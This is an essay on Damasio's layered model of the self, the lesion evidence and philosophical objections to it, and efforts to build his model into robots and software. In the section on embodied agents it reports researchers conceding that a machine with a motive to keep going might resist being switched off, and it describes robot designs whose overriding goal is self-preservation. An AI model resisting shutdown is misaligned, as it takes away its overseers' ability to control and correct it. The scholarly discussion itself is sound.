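# Antonio Damasio's layered model of the self and its use in machine consciousness research

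## What are the protoself, the core self and the autobiographical self?

In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio extended his work on how emotion and the state of the body affect reasoning into a theory of consciousness. He proposes that the brain builds the self in three layers. The protoself maps the body, the core self arises when an object changes that map, and the autobiographical self is made from memory and anticipation. Engineers have since used these layers as a plan for robots and software, although Damasio ties the protoself to a living body.

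Damasio wrote the book around two questions: how the brain constructs a mind, and how it then makes that mind conscious (USC Dornsife, *Who We Are*). For Damasio, a mind is a flow of images, and an "image" is any mental pattern, such as a sight, a melody or an ache in the gut. Images can come and go without anyone being aware of them. He answers the second question with a two-part hypothesis, which Tougaw (2013) reproduces from the book in *Keyterms, Methods, & Questions*. The hypothesis is that consciousness results when the brain adds a self process to a mind that is already awake, and that the brain builds this self process in stages.

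Damasio opens the book with an illustration of the first part. He wakes on a plane as it descends and knows at once that he is the one seeing the sights around him, flying home to Los Angeles with a to-do list. This required wakefulness and a mind with something in it, but Damasio is interested in the sense that the experience is his own.

### The protoself

Damasio's model starts from the body because the body gives the brain a fixed point of reference that the visual system cannot supply. In an earlier essay, *Mental self* (2003), Damasio illustrated this by asking the reader to look up from the page and back down again. The visual parts of the brain map the page, then the room, then the page again, while the body-sensing parts map the reader's own body throughout.

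The protoself is a set of such maps, refreshed from moment to moment, of the body's relatively stable aspects. Damasio distinguishes three groups. Interoceptive maps cover the body's interior, such as the heart, gut and blood chemistry. The body dies if these conditions stray far, so it keeps them within a narrow range, a process called homeostasis. A second group covers the body's general frame of head, trunk and limbs. The third covers what he calls the sensory portals, the parts of the body in which the sense organs sit, such as the eyes and the muscles that move them. The portal maps give experience a standpoint, so that a person sees a room from somewhere behind the eyes.

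A passage from the book in Seba.health's *Proto Self* puts the interoceptive part of the protoself in the upper brainstem and the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside each side of the brain. The portal part lies in the somatosensory cortices, which handle touch and body position, and in the frontal eye fields, which steer gaze. The two most important brainstem nuclei are the nucleus tractus solitarius and the parabrachial nucleus, which receive signals from the body's interior. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012), which Damasio co-wrote, adds the periaqueductal gray, also in the brainstem. The hypothalamus, just above the brainstem, works with the brainstem nuclei to keep the organism awake. Damasio treats the brainstem part as the foundation and holds that it can sustain a working protoself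 even after extensive damage to the cortical part. This claim is testable, and much of the lesion evidence bears on it.

The protoself runs all the time, without needing a trigger. During wakefulness it produces what Damasio calls primordial feelings, which are wordless feelings of having a living body. They fall somewhere between pleasure and pain and aren't attached to any particular object. In a later Nautilus essay, *I Feel, Therefore I Am*, he describes them as vague, diffuse and hard to place. When someone sits at a kitchen table, about to reach for a cup of coffee, her brain is already mapping her posture, the temperature of her hand and her heartbeat, and she has a faint background sense of being alive and perhaps a little tired. The protoself provides this map and feeling of her body, but not yet a self that knows about the cup.

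### The core self

A woman grasps a cup that is far too hot. Her hand jerks back before she feels any pain, her heart speeds up and her shoulders tense. Her brain's maps of her hand, posture and heartbeat change. Meanwhile, her visual cortex has been mapping the cup. In Damasio's model, the core self arises when her brain also represents how the cup and the changes in her body are related.

Damasio explained the mechanism most explicitly in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999). Tougaw breaks this mechanism into four images. One shows the object, another shows the condition of the body's interior, and a third shows how dealing with the object has changed that condition. The brain then makes a "second-order" image that combines the other three. The 2010 account keeps the idea but describes it as a sequence, in which an object engages the protoself and changes both the protoself and its primordial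 feelings. According to *Core-self and affective-self*, the 2010 book holds that this change increases attention to the object and produces a sense of owning the experience.

Each object that changes the protoself produces a new, brief pulse of the core self. Core consciousness, the consciousness that accompanies each pulse, covers one place and one moment, plus a glimpse of the instant before. It requires neither language nor much memory.

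Damasio locates the core self less precisely than the protoself, and he doesn't assign it to a single part of the brain. In 1999 his candidates for the second-order map were the superior colliculi (paired structures at the top of the brainstem that combine sight, sound and touch), the thalamus, the cingulate cortex and parts of the prefrontal cortex. By 2010 he held that the brainstem, thalamus and cerebral cortex each contribute to wakefulness, mind and self, with no one-to-one match between part and function. The thalamus relays signals between the other two, so it has an obvious role in a process that must combine body maps and object maps.

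The burn reached her brain through what Damasio calls the body loop, in which the body actually changes and nerves and the bloodstream carry signals of the change. He also describes a shortcut, the as-if body loop, in which the brain alters its body map as though the body had changed when it has not. The next morning she sees steam rising from a cup and feels a trace of yesterday's burn in her hand, though the hand is cool. When a stored link between a thing and the bodily state it once caused biases a later decision, such as reaching for the cup's handle, Damasio calls the link a somatic marker.

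### The autobiographical self

Araujo, Kaplan and Damasio (2013), in *Cortical Midline Structures and Autobiographical-Self Processes*, define the autobiographical self as a mental state that comes from retrieving and assembling memories of one's own life. A remembered or expected event acts on the protoself much as the cup did, and sets off its own core-self pulse. The autobiographical self arises when many such pulses occur together and the brain coordinates them.

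The burn then becomes an event in her life. The mug was a gift from her brother, it was the morning of a job interview, and she had made the same mistake last winter. Tomorrow she will let the coffee cool. Each of these thoughts slightly changes the body map, and all of them belong to the same person.

Damasio thinks the brain stores such events as dispositions, which are something like instructions for rebuilding an image, rather than as finished pictures. It keeps these dispositions in areas he calls convergence-divergence regions, and the rebuilt images appear in the same image spaces that perception uses. He suggests that the posteromedial cortices may coordinate this process. These areas lie on the inner surface of the brain towards the back and include the posterior cingulate, the precuneus and the retrosplenial cortex. Recordings cited by Philippi and colleagues give this idea some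 independent support, since electrodes near the retrosplenial cortex picked up a preferential response to autobiographical memories.

The autobiographical self comes with extended consciousness, which places a person at a point in her own history. Extended consciousness depends on core consciousness and working memory, and language enlarges it. Core consciousness does not depend on extended consciousness, so damage to memory should impair the autobiographical self but leave the core self intact. Anyone who loses the core self should lose the autobiographical self too.

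### From 1999 to 2010

Damasio's 2010 book changed his account of the protoself, the lowest layer, and this change affects both layers above it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in a review reported by Conscious Entities, dismissed the book as minor variations on what he had already published, which is about right for the upper two layers.

In Damasio's 1999 account, the proto-self (then hyphenated) was nonconscious. It mapped the organism's physical state, and feeling arose only when the second-order map linked that state to an object. In his 2010 account, the protoself produces feelings by itself, before any object appears. In a passage that Seba.health reproduces, Damasio writes that the protoself with its primordial feelings is probably a peak manifestation of consciousness in many species.

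In 2010 Damasio also gave the brainstem a larger role, arguing that feelings originate there and that the cortex elaborates on them afterwards. He had already predicted in 1999 that damage to the upper brainstem and hypothalamus, where the proto-self's structures are packed together, would disrupt consciousness more than damage higher up. He had previously reserved "image" for the mental side and "neural pattern" or "map" for the brain side, but in 2010 he used the terms almost interchangeably because he held that they refer to the same thing.

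### Evidence from brain damage

The main evidence that consciousness depends on the upper brainstem comes from strokes. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, Parvizi and Damasio (2003) reviewed the brain scans of 47 patients with brainstem strokes, 9 of whom had been in a coma. In 29 of the 38 who had not, the damage lay outside the tegmentum (the brainstem's inner core), and in the other 9 it reached only a very small part of the tegmentum on one side. Seven of the 9 comatose patients had tegmental damage on both sides. Of all 9, 4 had damage in the pons alone and 5 in the upper pons and midbrain. Four of the comatose patients developed a fatal fever with no infection, which suggests that the structures supporting consciousness lie close to those that keep the body alive.

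The lesions overlapped most in an area that includes the parabrachial nucleus. Damasio's theory predicts this, but the same area also contains the locus coeruleus and part of the raphe complex, which help to keep the brain awake. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* attributes coma to combined injuries across an arousal network rather than to the loss of any single nucleus. A comatose patient has lost wakefulness, mind and self together, and because the patient can't be roused, there is no way to tell whether the protoself was lost first or is still there. The strokes show that consciousness needs this part of the brainstem, but not that it needs it to produce a self.

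The opposite case is more informative because the patients can talk. Some neuroscientists had proposed that all human feeling and self-awareness depend on the insula. Philippi and colleagues tested this on a man they call R, whose brain a herpes infection had severely damaged in 1980. He had lost about 90% of his insula, about 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, and much of his medial prefrontal cortex and the memory structures of both temporal lobes. His brainstem, thalamus and most of the cortical areas at the back of his brain were largely intact.

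An experimenter secretly smudged R's nose with black eye shadow. Fifteen minutes later, R saw himself in a mirror, wiped off the smudge and said, "I wonder how that got there?" On two consecutive days, he correctly sorted 32 photographs by whether they included him. Like healthy people, he found his own tickling weaker than the experimenter's. When a computer took over his cursor for varying stretches of each trial, his ratings of his control matched those of healthy volunteers. Asked what it was like to be him, he called himself a normal person with a bad memory.

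What R had lost also fits the model. He can hardly form new memories, and his picture of himself seems to have stopped around the time of the illness. He rates himself an introvert. His mother and sister, who have watched him become talkative and outgoing since, rate him an extravert. This is roughly the pattern Damasio would predict, with an autobiographical self that no longer updates on top of a core self that still works. (R cannot smell anything either, and flatly denies it. When he failed to identify a lemon until the blindfold came off, he explained, "I guess sight makes things easier.")

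Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, describe another patient like R. The same kind of infection had destroyed this patient's insula on both sides, but they found every aspect of feeling intact. They conclude that feelings arise first below the cortex and that the cortex repeats them and connects them to decisions and imagination. *Roles of the insular cortex in the modulation of pain* (2009) describes two people with extensive insula damage who rated experimental pain as substantially more intense than other people did, which would be surprising if pain came from the insula.

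If a function survives the loss of a brain region, that region was not necessary for it. Philippi and colleagues point out that this holds even if R's brain reorganised itself after the illness, since a function that can move elsewhere did not strictly need its original region. R's case is therefore serious evidence against the strong claim for the insula. It gives much less support to Damasio's positive claim for the brainstem, because R's brainstem was undamaged, but so was much of his cortex, including the posteromedial areas. His case is equally compatible with feelings that begin in the brainstem and feelings that his remaining cortex produces. Children born with almost no cortex, whom Philippi and colleagues also mention, come closer to a test of the brainstem claim, since they show basic emotion and what look like signs of a core self. But they can't describe what they feel, so observers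 have to infer it from behaviour.

One result from R doesn't fit easily with a simple brainstem account. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave him a drug that makes the heart pound, and he could report his heartbeat about as well as anyone. When they also numbed the skin of his chest, he lost the ability completely, while the comparison subjects kept it. He had apparently been feeling his heart through his skin. Without the insula or sensation from the skin, an intact brainstem was not enough for him to report his heartbeat. He may still have had some vaguer feeling of his body's interior, which is all a primordial feeling is supposed to be, but it's hard to see how anyone could test that.

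Damasio co-wrote the coma study and both insula studies. None of these studies includes a decisive case, which would be an awake, talking patient with an intact cortex but no working parabrachial nucleus or nucleus tractus solitarius.

### The objections of Block and Searle

Philosophers wrote the two best-known reviews of the book, and neither was persuaded by it. Ned Block, in his *New York Times* review, *What Was I Thinking?* (2010), accuses Damasio of conflating phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have a headache or taste chocolate, with self-consciousness, which involves knowing that one exists, reflecting and deliberating. Block thinks that many animals have phenomenal consciousness but perhaps only humans have self-consciousness, and that Damasio makes the first depend on the second.

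Block's counterexamples are good. Dreams can be vivid while reflection is almost absent. Adrian Owen and Steven Laureys asked patients who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine either playing tennis or walking through their homes, which activate different brain areas. One patient used the two to mean "yes" and "no" and answered five of six simple questions. Block also cites an experiment by Rafi Malach in which people sorted pictures quickly. They plainly saw the pictures, but the brain circuits for examining one's own reactions were inhibited, and they reported little self-awareness.

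Damasio has answers to some of this. He holds that the vegetative patients' responses could come from unconscious mental processes. He describes dreams as mind processes "unassisted by consciousness" and admits that they are paradoxical. He thinks it "highly likely" that animals are conscious. Block replies that these views don't fit together, and asks why chickens would be conscious but not dreamers or a patient who can answer questions.

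Block's criticism is partly aimed at the wrong layer of Damasio's model. The demanding self he describes matches Damasio's formal definition of consciousness, which requires knowledge of one's own existence and surroundings. It doesn't match the core self, which needs no reflection or deliberation, and still less the protoself. Malach's subjects had stopped examining themselves, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they had stopped experiencing the pictures as their own. A chicken could easily have a protoself and a core self. But this defence makes the other cases worse for Damasio. If feeling can exist in these lower layers, he has little reason to deny it to a dreamer, and he has to abandon his formal definition.

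In the New York Review of Books, John Searle raises a deeper objection to Damasio's explanation of consciousness as the result of a self meeting an unconscious mind. If the self is not already conscious, Searle argues, Damasio hasn't explained why the meeting should produce consciousness, and if it is, he has assumed what he set out to explain. Searle thinks the book commits Damasio to a self that is already conscious, because Damasio describes it in terms of feelings. He quotes a passage near the end in which Damasio says that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are part of the self and also the grounding of the protoself. Searle says that qualia are conscious states, so the account is circular.

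Damasio's 2010 revision exposes him to this charge of circularity. The nonconscious proto-self of 1999 was not circular, though it faced Searle's other question of why a map of a map should feel like anything. Searle mentions exchanging emails with Damasio about how to interpret the 2010 book, but prints no reply to the charge. The book's nearest answer is its account of primordial feelings, in which body and brainstem are so tightly coupled that they nearly fuse and neurons become "extensions of the flesh". On that account, feeling comes from the coupling and doesn't require a self to exist first.

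That breaks the circle, but it also changes what the three layers explain. If the protoself already feels, the core self and the autobiographical self explain how feelings come to have an owner and a history, but no longer why there is any feeling at all. Searle would probably accept the first part, since he agrees that a theory has to explain why experiences come as "mine", though he suspects that consciousness produces the sense of self rather than the reverse. The lesion studies can't settle the order, because R has both consciousness and a sense of self. Damasio still has to defend his basic claim that signals from a living body are felt when a map of anything else would not be.

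## Why does Damasio tie the protoself to a living body?

Damasio defends this claim by asking what feelings are for, starting with homeostasis, which existed long before brains. In a passage from his 2010 book that Tougaw reproduces, he writes that a body must maintain homeostasis "at all costs". Bacteria and plants do this without nerves. Damasio and Damasio (2024) write in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* that these organisms detect and respond to changes covertly, without feeling. So Damasio doesn't think homeostasis always produces feeling.

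In Damasio's account, feeling begins with nervous systems. He says in Nautilus' *Antonio Damasio Tells Us Why Pain Is Necessary* that nervous systems exist to assist the rest of the organism. An animal with many organs has to balance their needs, and a brain that maps the whole body can do that. Some of the conditions it maps help the animal survive and others threaten its survival, and Damasio holds that the animal experiences this difference as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. In his Nautilus essay, he calls the feeling an "examination grade" on the animal's success at living.

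The self begins with these feelings because they always belong to someone. A thirsty person, for example, doesn't have to work out whose thirst it is. Damasio writes in his latest book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, that these feelings "unequivocally point to an owner" (quoted in Cooperman, 2026, *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*).

Damasio's argument is weakest where it moves from a map that tracks good and bad conditions to a map that is felt. His reason, quoted in Closer To Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness*, is that consciousness lets an organism regulate its life deliberately rather than blindly, so natural selection favoured it. This would explain why evolution kept feelings once they existed, but not why the maps felt like anything to begin with, since an unfelt signal with the same effect on behaviour would have been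 just as useful. Bacteria act on what they detect without feeling it, and the woman with the hot cup pulled her hand away before it hurt. Both examples count against Cooperman's stronger claim that we couldn't act on homeostatic feelings unless they were conscious.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) make a better version of the argument in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*. They imagine animals trapped in a burning building, where the usual breathing reflexes no longer restore the balance of oxygen and carbon dioxide. An animal that feels its suffocation easing or getting worse can try something, notice whether it helps and change course before it dies. On this view, the function of feeling is to handle situations that reflexes don't cover. That function is more plausible, but Solms and colleagues use it to argue that a machine could feel.

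### Traffic between body and brain

Damasio also thinks the body map is physically different from the brain's other maps. The regions that map the body can map nothing else, and in 2003 he called them the body's "captive audience." Nerves carry some of the body's signals to the brain, but chemicals in the blood also act directly on regions such as the hypothalamus and the area postrema.

The brain also changes the body it maps. When oxygen runs low, the brainstem detects the shortage and makes the person gasp for air, which changes the condition the brainstem is mapping. By contrast, mapping a coffee cup doesn't change the cup. The brain's effect on the body is part of what Damasio means when he writes that there is little distance between a feeling and the thing felt, and it's his main reason for denying that the protoself is an ordinary representation.

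Two-way interaction can't be enough for a protoself, though, since a thermostat both measures and heats a room, and nobody thinks it has one. In the passages that Cooperman describes, Damasio adds that the feeling self depends on old types of neuron that lack the usual fatty insulation, work in a graded, analogue way, and mix closely with other kinds of tissue. These features distinguish a nerve in the gut from a cable in a robot. But Damasio doesn't explain why this mixing should produce a feeling, or why a machine with equally close connections would lack one.

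### The feeling machine

Damasio discusses machines early in *Self Comes to Mind*, published in Brazil as *E o cérebro criou o Homem* (Damásio, 2011), several chapters before he explains in detail how the brain builds the self. In the chapter on life regulation, he compares machines with cells and multicellular organisms, between a section on the origins of homeostasis and one on biological value. This placement suggests that he sees the difference between organisms and machines as a matter of life and value. A reviewer was blunter in *The Symphony of Self*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, and compared artificial selves to paper airplanes beside real ones. But paper airplanes do fly, so the comparison leaves open which of the shared abilities matter.

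In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose a kind of robot that might qualify as having a protoself. They point out that AI researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Their robots would have an overriding goal of their own, to preserve themselves. Each robot would keep its internal condition within a workable range and evaluate its behaviour by the effect on that condition.

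This is why Man and Damasio want soft materials. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes ordinary robot bodies as hard, inert material that, apart from a few specialised sensors, is insensitive to changes in temperature, flow or chemistry. A soft body stretches, dents and tears, so it has much more to register and can be damaged in many more ways. Man and Damasio drew on electronic skins that detect and locate damage, soft circuits that repair themselves, and neural networks that combine sight, sound and touch into a shared representation. A robot with both a soft, sensing body and such a network could connect the look of a sharp edge with the cut it made, which is close to what the core self does in Damasio's model.

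They expected such a machine to have "equivalents to feeling", perform better across different environments, and serve as a platform for investigating consciousness, but they didn't promise that it would be conscious. In a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), they wrote that existing robots don't represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it "in a mental space". Their design would supply both the state and the representation, and they hoped to find out, among other things, whether any experience came with them.

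A later paper that Damasio co-wrote, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), moves further from biology. It defines vulnerability and mortality so that a programmer can add them to a simulated agent. An agent is vulnerable if its surroundings can damage its sensors, its means of acting or the rules by which it chooses. It is mortal if it can enter a state from which it can never act again, so a game character that restarts after dying isn't mortal. The researchers ran no simulations themselves, but they list ways to give an agent these weaknesses. Its vision could blur as its energy ran down, its motors could weaken with use, and the program could periodically wipe parts of its memory.

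They also theorise that emotion begins with changes in how likely an agent thinks it is to survive, but they don't say that a simulated agent would feel these changes. They concede that a machine with a motive to keep going might resist being switched off. They answer that powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, but this is a guess about future machines.

### Damasio's position in 2026

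In *Feeling & Knowing* (2021), Damasio wrote that uploading your consciousness to the cloud would be like reading a recipe instead of eating the meal, as Undark (2021) reported. In *Natural Intelligence*, as quoted by Cooperman, he writes that large language models have no body and so "no possibility of such feelings". He argues that artificial minds aren't alive, so they don't have to keep themselves alive and "have nothing to lose".

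He is less categorical about robots. The book allows that something might develop that gives a machine a sense of itself, but says it won't be a consciousness like ours. When the interviewer for Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) asked whether a body could make an AI vulnerable enough to be conscious, he answered that it could, but that the result would be different. He agreed that a robot is vulnerable in a way, since someone can unplug it or take an axe to it. But he said that a human life goes from birth through growth and decline to death, while a robot has an on-off switch that will always work the same way. When the interviewer asked whether a programmer could build in decay, he replied, "It could, but nobody knows enough about robots."

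These statements are hard to reconcile. Damasio also writes that we must be able to feel to become conscious, and he says that robots don't have a life. If a robot could still be conscious, either it could feel without being alive or it could be conscious without feeling. His theory rules out the second possibility, so he seems committed to the first. On the most charitable reading, he thinks some kind of vulnerability is necessary for any consciousness, and a living body is necessary only for one like ours. That is a much weaker claim than "consciousness requires life", and his remarks about language models are compatible with either claim.

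### What his evidence supports

Damasio's argument combines three claims about what a self needs: a map of a body, regulation that can fail to keep the system going, and, most strongly, life. A robot could meet the first two requirements without being alive, so it matters which of the claims the evidence supports.

The lesion studies bear mostly on the body map, because the part of the brainstem that people need for consciousness includes nuclei that help make that map. Damasio now claims more than the published cases support. He told Nautilus that of the many patients with complete loss of consciousness he and his colleagues have studied, "every single one" had damage to the brainstem as opposed to the cortex. The 2003 series can't support that contrast because it included only patients with brainstem strokes. Damasio also says that after such damage a person can have a mind that doesn't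 belong to anyone, but a patient in a coma can't confirm this.

Researchers can't use the lesions to separate the effect of mapping the body from the effect of having survival at stake, because the same small region both maps the body and helps regulate it. A stroke that destroys the map is also likely to disturb regulation, as it probably did in the four comatose patients with unexplained fevers. To test whether the stakes matter by themselves, researchers would need someone whose brain mapped the body normally but whose survival didn't depend on anything it mapped, and no such person exists.

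Everyone in these studies was alive, whether conscious or not, so the studies can show which parts of a living creature matter for consciousness, but not whether something that isn't alive could be conscious. Damasio's comparison of species has the same limit. It runs from bacteria, which he thinks don't feel, to birds and mammals, which he thinks do. If he's right, life isn't enough for feeling, but the comparison doesn't show that life is necessary.

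### Could artificial regulation do the same work?

Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what a system does and how it's organised, not on what it's made of. Solms and colleagues make the functionalist case that is hardest for Damasio, because they share his view that feeling is the basic form of consciousness and grew out of homeostasis. They are building a software agent that has to meet three competing needs to "survive" in a simple virtual world. The agent can't read the state of its simulated body directly, so it infers from limited signals which need is most urgent and chooses actions according to how confident it is that they'll help.

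They argue that a system like this has everything that makes up a feeling. Its condition is good or bad from its own point of view. Its needs differ in kind, just as an animal that is overheating and suffocating can't get more air by cooling down. At any moment, only the most urgent need controls its choices, much as a lecturer may notice a full bladder only when the talk is over.

Solms and colleagues also consider how to test whether their agent has experience. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and machine consciousness chose the best single test, which is whether an animal keeps returning to a place where it received a drug such as cocaine. Zebrafish do this even though cocaine meets no nutritional need, which suggests that they like how it feels. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave similarly if signals that once led to a satisfied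 need stopped doing so. But they concede that a machine with no experience could pass because of a faulty sensor, so they base their argument on the agent's internal mechanism.

I don't think the mechanism settles it.

Needs that differ in kind require separate variables, but having separate variables isn't enough for feeling. A spreadsheet has separate columns for height and weight, and it feels nothing. Solms and colleagues answer that the brain also runs on simple signals, and that anyone who rejects every mechanism is asking for something "spooky". This answers a critic who thinks no mechanism could explain feeling, but Damasio thinks one does, and he can reply that their agent lacks it. When the agent "dies", the computer is unaffected, and its makers can run the program again.

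The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whose view is close to Damasio's, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Yet Solms and colleagues quote a forthcoming article in which Seth allows that robots with physical bodies could have real, non-biological homeostasis. They would still lack autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own parts. Solms and colleagues read Seth as accepting that such robots would be "artificially alive" and conscious, and they take this as support for their own project. But Seth's concession is about robots whose physical structure is at risk, and the agent in Solms and colleagues' project has only a simulated body.

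Other functionalists would also drop the requirement that a conscious system have something at stake. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out their position that self-maintenance and metabolism are features of human consciousness, not of consciousness as such. Damasio can answer that without homeostatic feelings, nothing would make an experience anyone's own. That follows from his theory, but a functionalist who rejects the theory has no reason to accept it.

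### Flat batteries and imagined burns

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) treats a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as restoring homeostasis when it runs low on power and drives back to its charger. If that is all Damasio requires, robot vacuum cleaners already have something like a protoself.

Damasio's best reply is that a flat battery doesn't harm the Roomba, which carries on once recharged, whereas a living body starts to fall apart when its metabolism stops. This is a good reason to exclude the Roomba, but the difference is one of degree. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity ceases, stop the circulation briefly and then restart it, and the patient wakes up as the same person. Engineers could also build a robot that permanently lost its memory whenever its power failed. Such a robot would have a great deal to lose without being alive, so the reply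 supports the claim that a protoself needs something to lose better than the claim that it needs a living body.

Damasio's own as-if body loop raises a different problem, because it lets the brain produce a feeling by altering its map of the body without changing the body itself. The woman who sees steam feels a trace of yesterday's burn, though nothing in her hand has changed to match. If so, perhaps the brain needs only the map, and not the body, to produce feelings.

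Damasio can say that when a person imagines a burn, the as-if loop only modifies a protoself that her body is already sustaining. Her heart is beating and her brainstem is receiving signals from it while she imagines the burn. She also learned what a burn feels like from a real one. The point about learning is weaker, because a machine could in principle receive a copy of a map that a living body had shaped. The point about her present body is stronger, because nobody has observed the as-if loop in a brain that receives no signals from a body. Even if an isolated brain could feel, it would still be living tissue that needed oxygen and sugar, so it would show only that feeling doesn't need the rest of the body, not that feeling doesn't need life.

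## How have the layers been written into software and robots?

The as-if body loop is one of the easier parts of Damasio's theory to program. Bosse, Jonker and Treur (2008), in *Formalisation of Damasio's Theory of Emotion, Feeling and Core Consciousness*, needed only one of their simulation's eleven rules for it. They aimed to state Damasio's account of core consciousness exactly enough for a computer to run it, and based their model on the 1999 version of the theory in *The Feeling of What Happens*.

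### From music to shivers

In Bosse and colleagues' example, a woman hears music so special that it sends shivers down her back. Each rule in the simulation links two states, so that when the first has held for a set time, the second follows after a set delay. The music activates sensors in her ears, which produce a representation of the music in her brain. This representation prepares her body to respond, and she shivers. Bosse and colleagues call everything up to this point an emotion, and none of it is conscious.

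In two more rules, sensors in her body register the shivers, and her brain forms a representation of her shivering body. This representation is the feeling, which is still unconscious in the 1999 theory. The as-if rule skips the body and goes straight from the preparation to the representation. Each state is either on or off, although Bosse and colleagues intend it to stand for a large pattern of neural activity.

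Core consciousness, or "feeling a feeling", requires her brain to register that the music changed her body. Bosse and colleagues added three internal states for this:

- s0 comes on when her brain represents neither music nor shivers.
- s1 comes on if s0 has already occurred and her brain now represents the music but not yet the shivers.
- s2 comes on if s1 has already occurred and her brain now represents both.

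The model's states correspond to three moments in Damasio's account: the protoself exists, an object appears, and the object changes the protoself. State s2 represents core consciousness. Once s2 has occurred, a final rule lets the listener talk about the music, for instance by saying that she loves the song.

None of these rules tests what caused the shivers. If an unnoticed draught makes her shiver just after the music starts, the model still reaches s2 and attributes the shivers to the music. Bosse and colleagues called this "false core consciousness", and Damasio confirmed to them that it happens. This is a good result for such a small model, because they found the error by studying the rules rather than deliberately including it.

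A drawback of the model is that s0 and s1 stay on once they have come on. After her first piece of music, s2 will therefore follow whenever music and shivers coincide, whichever began first. Damasio's core self arises anew in each pulse, so the model describes a first encounter better than later ones. The model also leaves out the increased attention to the object that Damasio includes in the same process.

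### What the automatic checks verified

Bosse and colleagues also asked what s2 represents. On a simple philosophical account, an internal state represents whatever reliably causes it, so a state that occurs only when a horse is nearby represents the horse. This account works for s0 but not for s2, which depends on a history of silence without shivers, then music without shivers, then music with shivers. So they used a broader account, on which a state can represent a sequence of events.

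They specified this sequence twice, once in terms of the real music and shivers and once in terms of only the brain's representations of them. The version using representations is closer to what Damasio means by a second-order map. It also covers the as-if loop, in which the woman does not shiver.

A program then compared records of the simulation with these specifications and with the overall claim that music eventually leads to s2, and everything matched. Since another run might still have failed, Bosse and colleagues also showed logically that the rules for the body loop together imply the overall claim.

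These checks show that the rules work as their designers intended, which would be true even if Damasio were wrong about the brain. They also can't show that s2 deserves the name "core consciousness". It needs only two on-off inputs and a memory of two earlier combinations, and even a washing machine tracks longer sequences. Bosse and colleagues captured the order of events in Damasio's theory, but whatever makes those events conscious would have to be in the neural patterns that the model represents as on-off states.

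### SEAI and its three modules

Cominelli, Mazzei and De Rossi (2018) considered this model the best formalisation of Damasio's theory and used it as the design for a robot's control system, SEAI (Social Emotional Artificial Intelligence). The system consists mainly of if-then rules that act on a list of facts, which serves as the robot's working memory. They took the layers from *The Feeling of What Happens* and the somatic markers from the earlier *Descartes' Error* (1994). They dropped the model's exact timings, which they thought unsuitable for a robot in an unpredictable world, and mostly used priorities to control the order of the rules.

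SEAI describes an emotion with two numbers between -1 and 1. Valence measures how pleasant it is, and arousal measures how activated the robot is. The emotion module converts what the robot perceives into a "body preparation", a pair of these numbers that the robot's face then expresses. The designers chose the pairs in advance. For example, someone standing too close produces a valence of -0.5 and an arousal of -0.6, and a greeting produces 0.21 and 0.6. The reaction lasts exactly as long as its cause. Cominelli and colleagues say that this module gives the robot a protoself.

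The feeling module adds an "emotional state" that, like a mood, builds up gradually and can outlast its cause. The robot's face now expresses a blend of this mood and its immediate reaction, and the influence factor, k, is the mood's share of the blend. The printed formula multiplies the reaction by (k - 1), which must be a mistake for (1 - k). With k at 0.1, the printed version would multiply the reaction by -0.9 and turn a look of interest into a look of displeasure. The corrected version gives 90% reaction and 10% mood. According to Cominelli and colleagues, the robot now has core consciousness.

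Their last module, named FOF after "feeling of a feeling", adds somatic markers. The program calculates the strength of the mood as the square root of valence squared plus arousal squared. If the strength passes a threshold, it stores a marker with three parts: an identity number for the person or thing responsible, the mood's valence multiplied by 100, and the current body preparation. When the robot meets the same person again, the marker restores that body preparation. Cominelli and colleagues treat this step as the as-if body loop and say that the module produces extended consciousness.

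### Three visitors to a robot head

They tested SEAI on FACE, a robot head that looks like a woman and has 32 motors to move its face and neck. It sat on a motionless mannequin in an ordinary office. Three visitors came in one at a time:

- The first did not greet the robot, stood much too close, folded his arms and left.
- The second greeted it, came too close, stepped back at once and talked for a while.
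- The third greeted it warmly, smiled and talked a lot.

In a fourth scene, all three returned and stood at different distances for about 30 seconds without doing anything to attract attention. Cominelli and colleagues recorded the scenes with a depth camera and replayed them to the robot under three conditions. The first used the emotion module, the second added the feeling module, and the third added the somatic markers. Throughout, a separate attention module made the robot look at anyone who spoke or raised a hand, and otherwise at the nearest person.

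With only the emotion module, the robot reacted to each visitor but kept no record of them. In the fourth scene it looked at the rude visitor, who happened to be nearest, with a neutral face. With the feeling module added, the robot changed expressions more smoothly but still looked at him.

Somatic markers changed this. In the first scene, the rude visitor drove the strength of the robot's mood past the threshold of 0.75 after 15.5 seconds, and at 15.83 seconds the program gave him a marker of -74.4. The friendly visitor later earned a positive marker. When all three returned, the robot looked at the friendly visitor, with a pleasant expression. The second visitor had never moved its mood far enough to earn a marker, and the robot ignored him. (The gap between 15.5 and 15.83 seconds exposes another slip. Cominelli and colleagues give the length of one cycle as 0.33 milliseconds, but the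 timings show that it was 0.33 seconds.)

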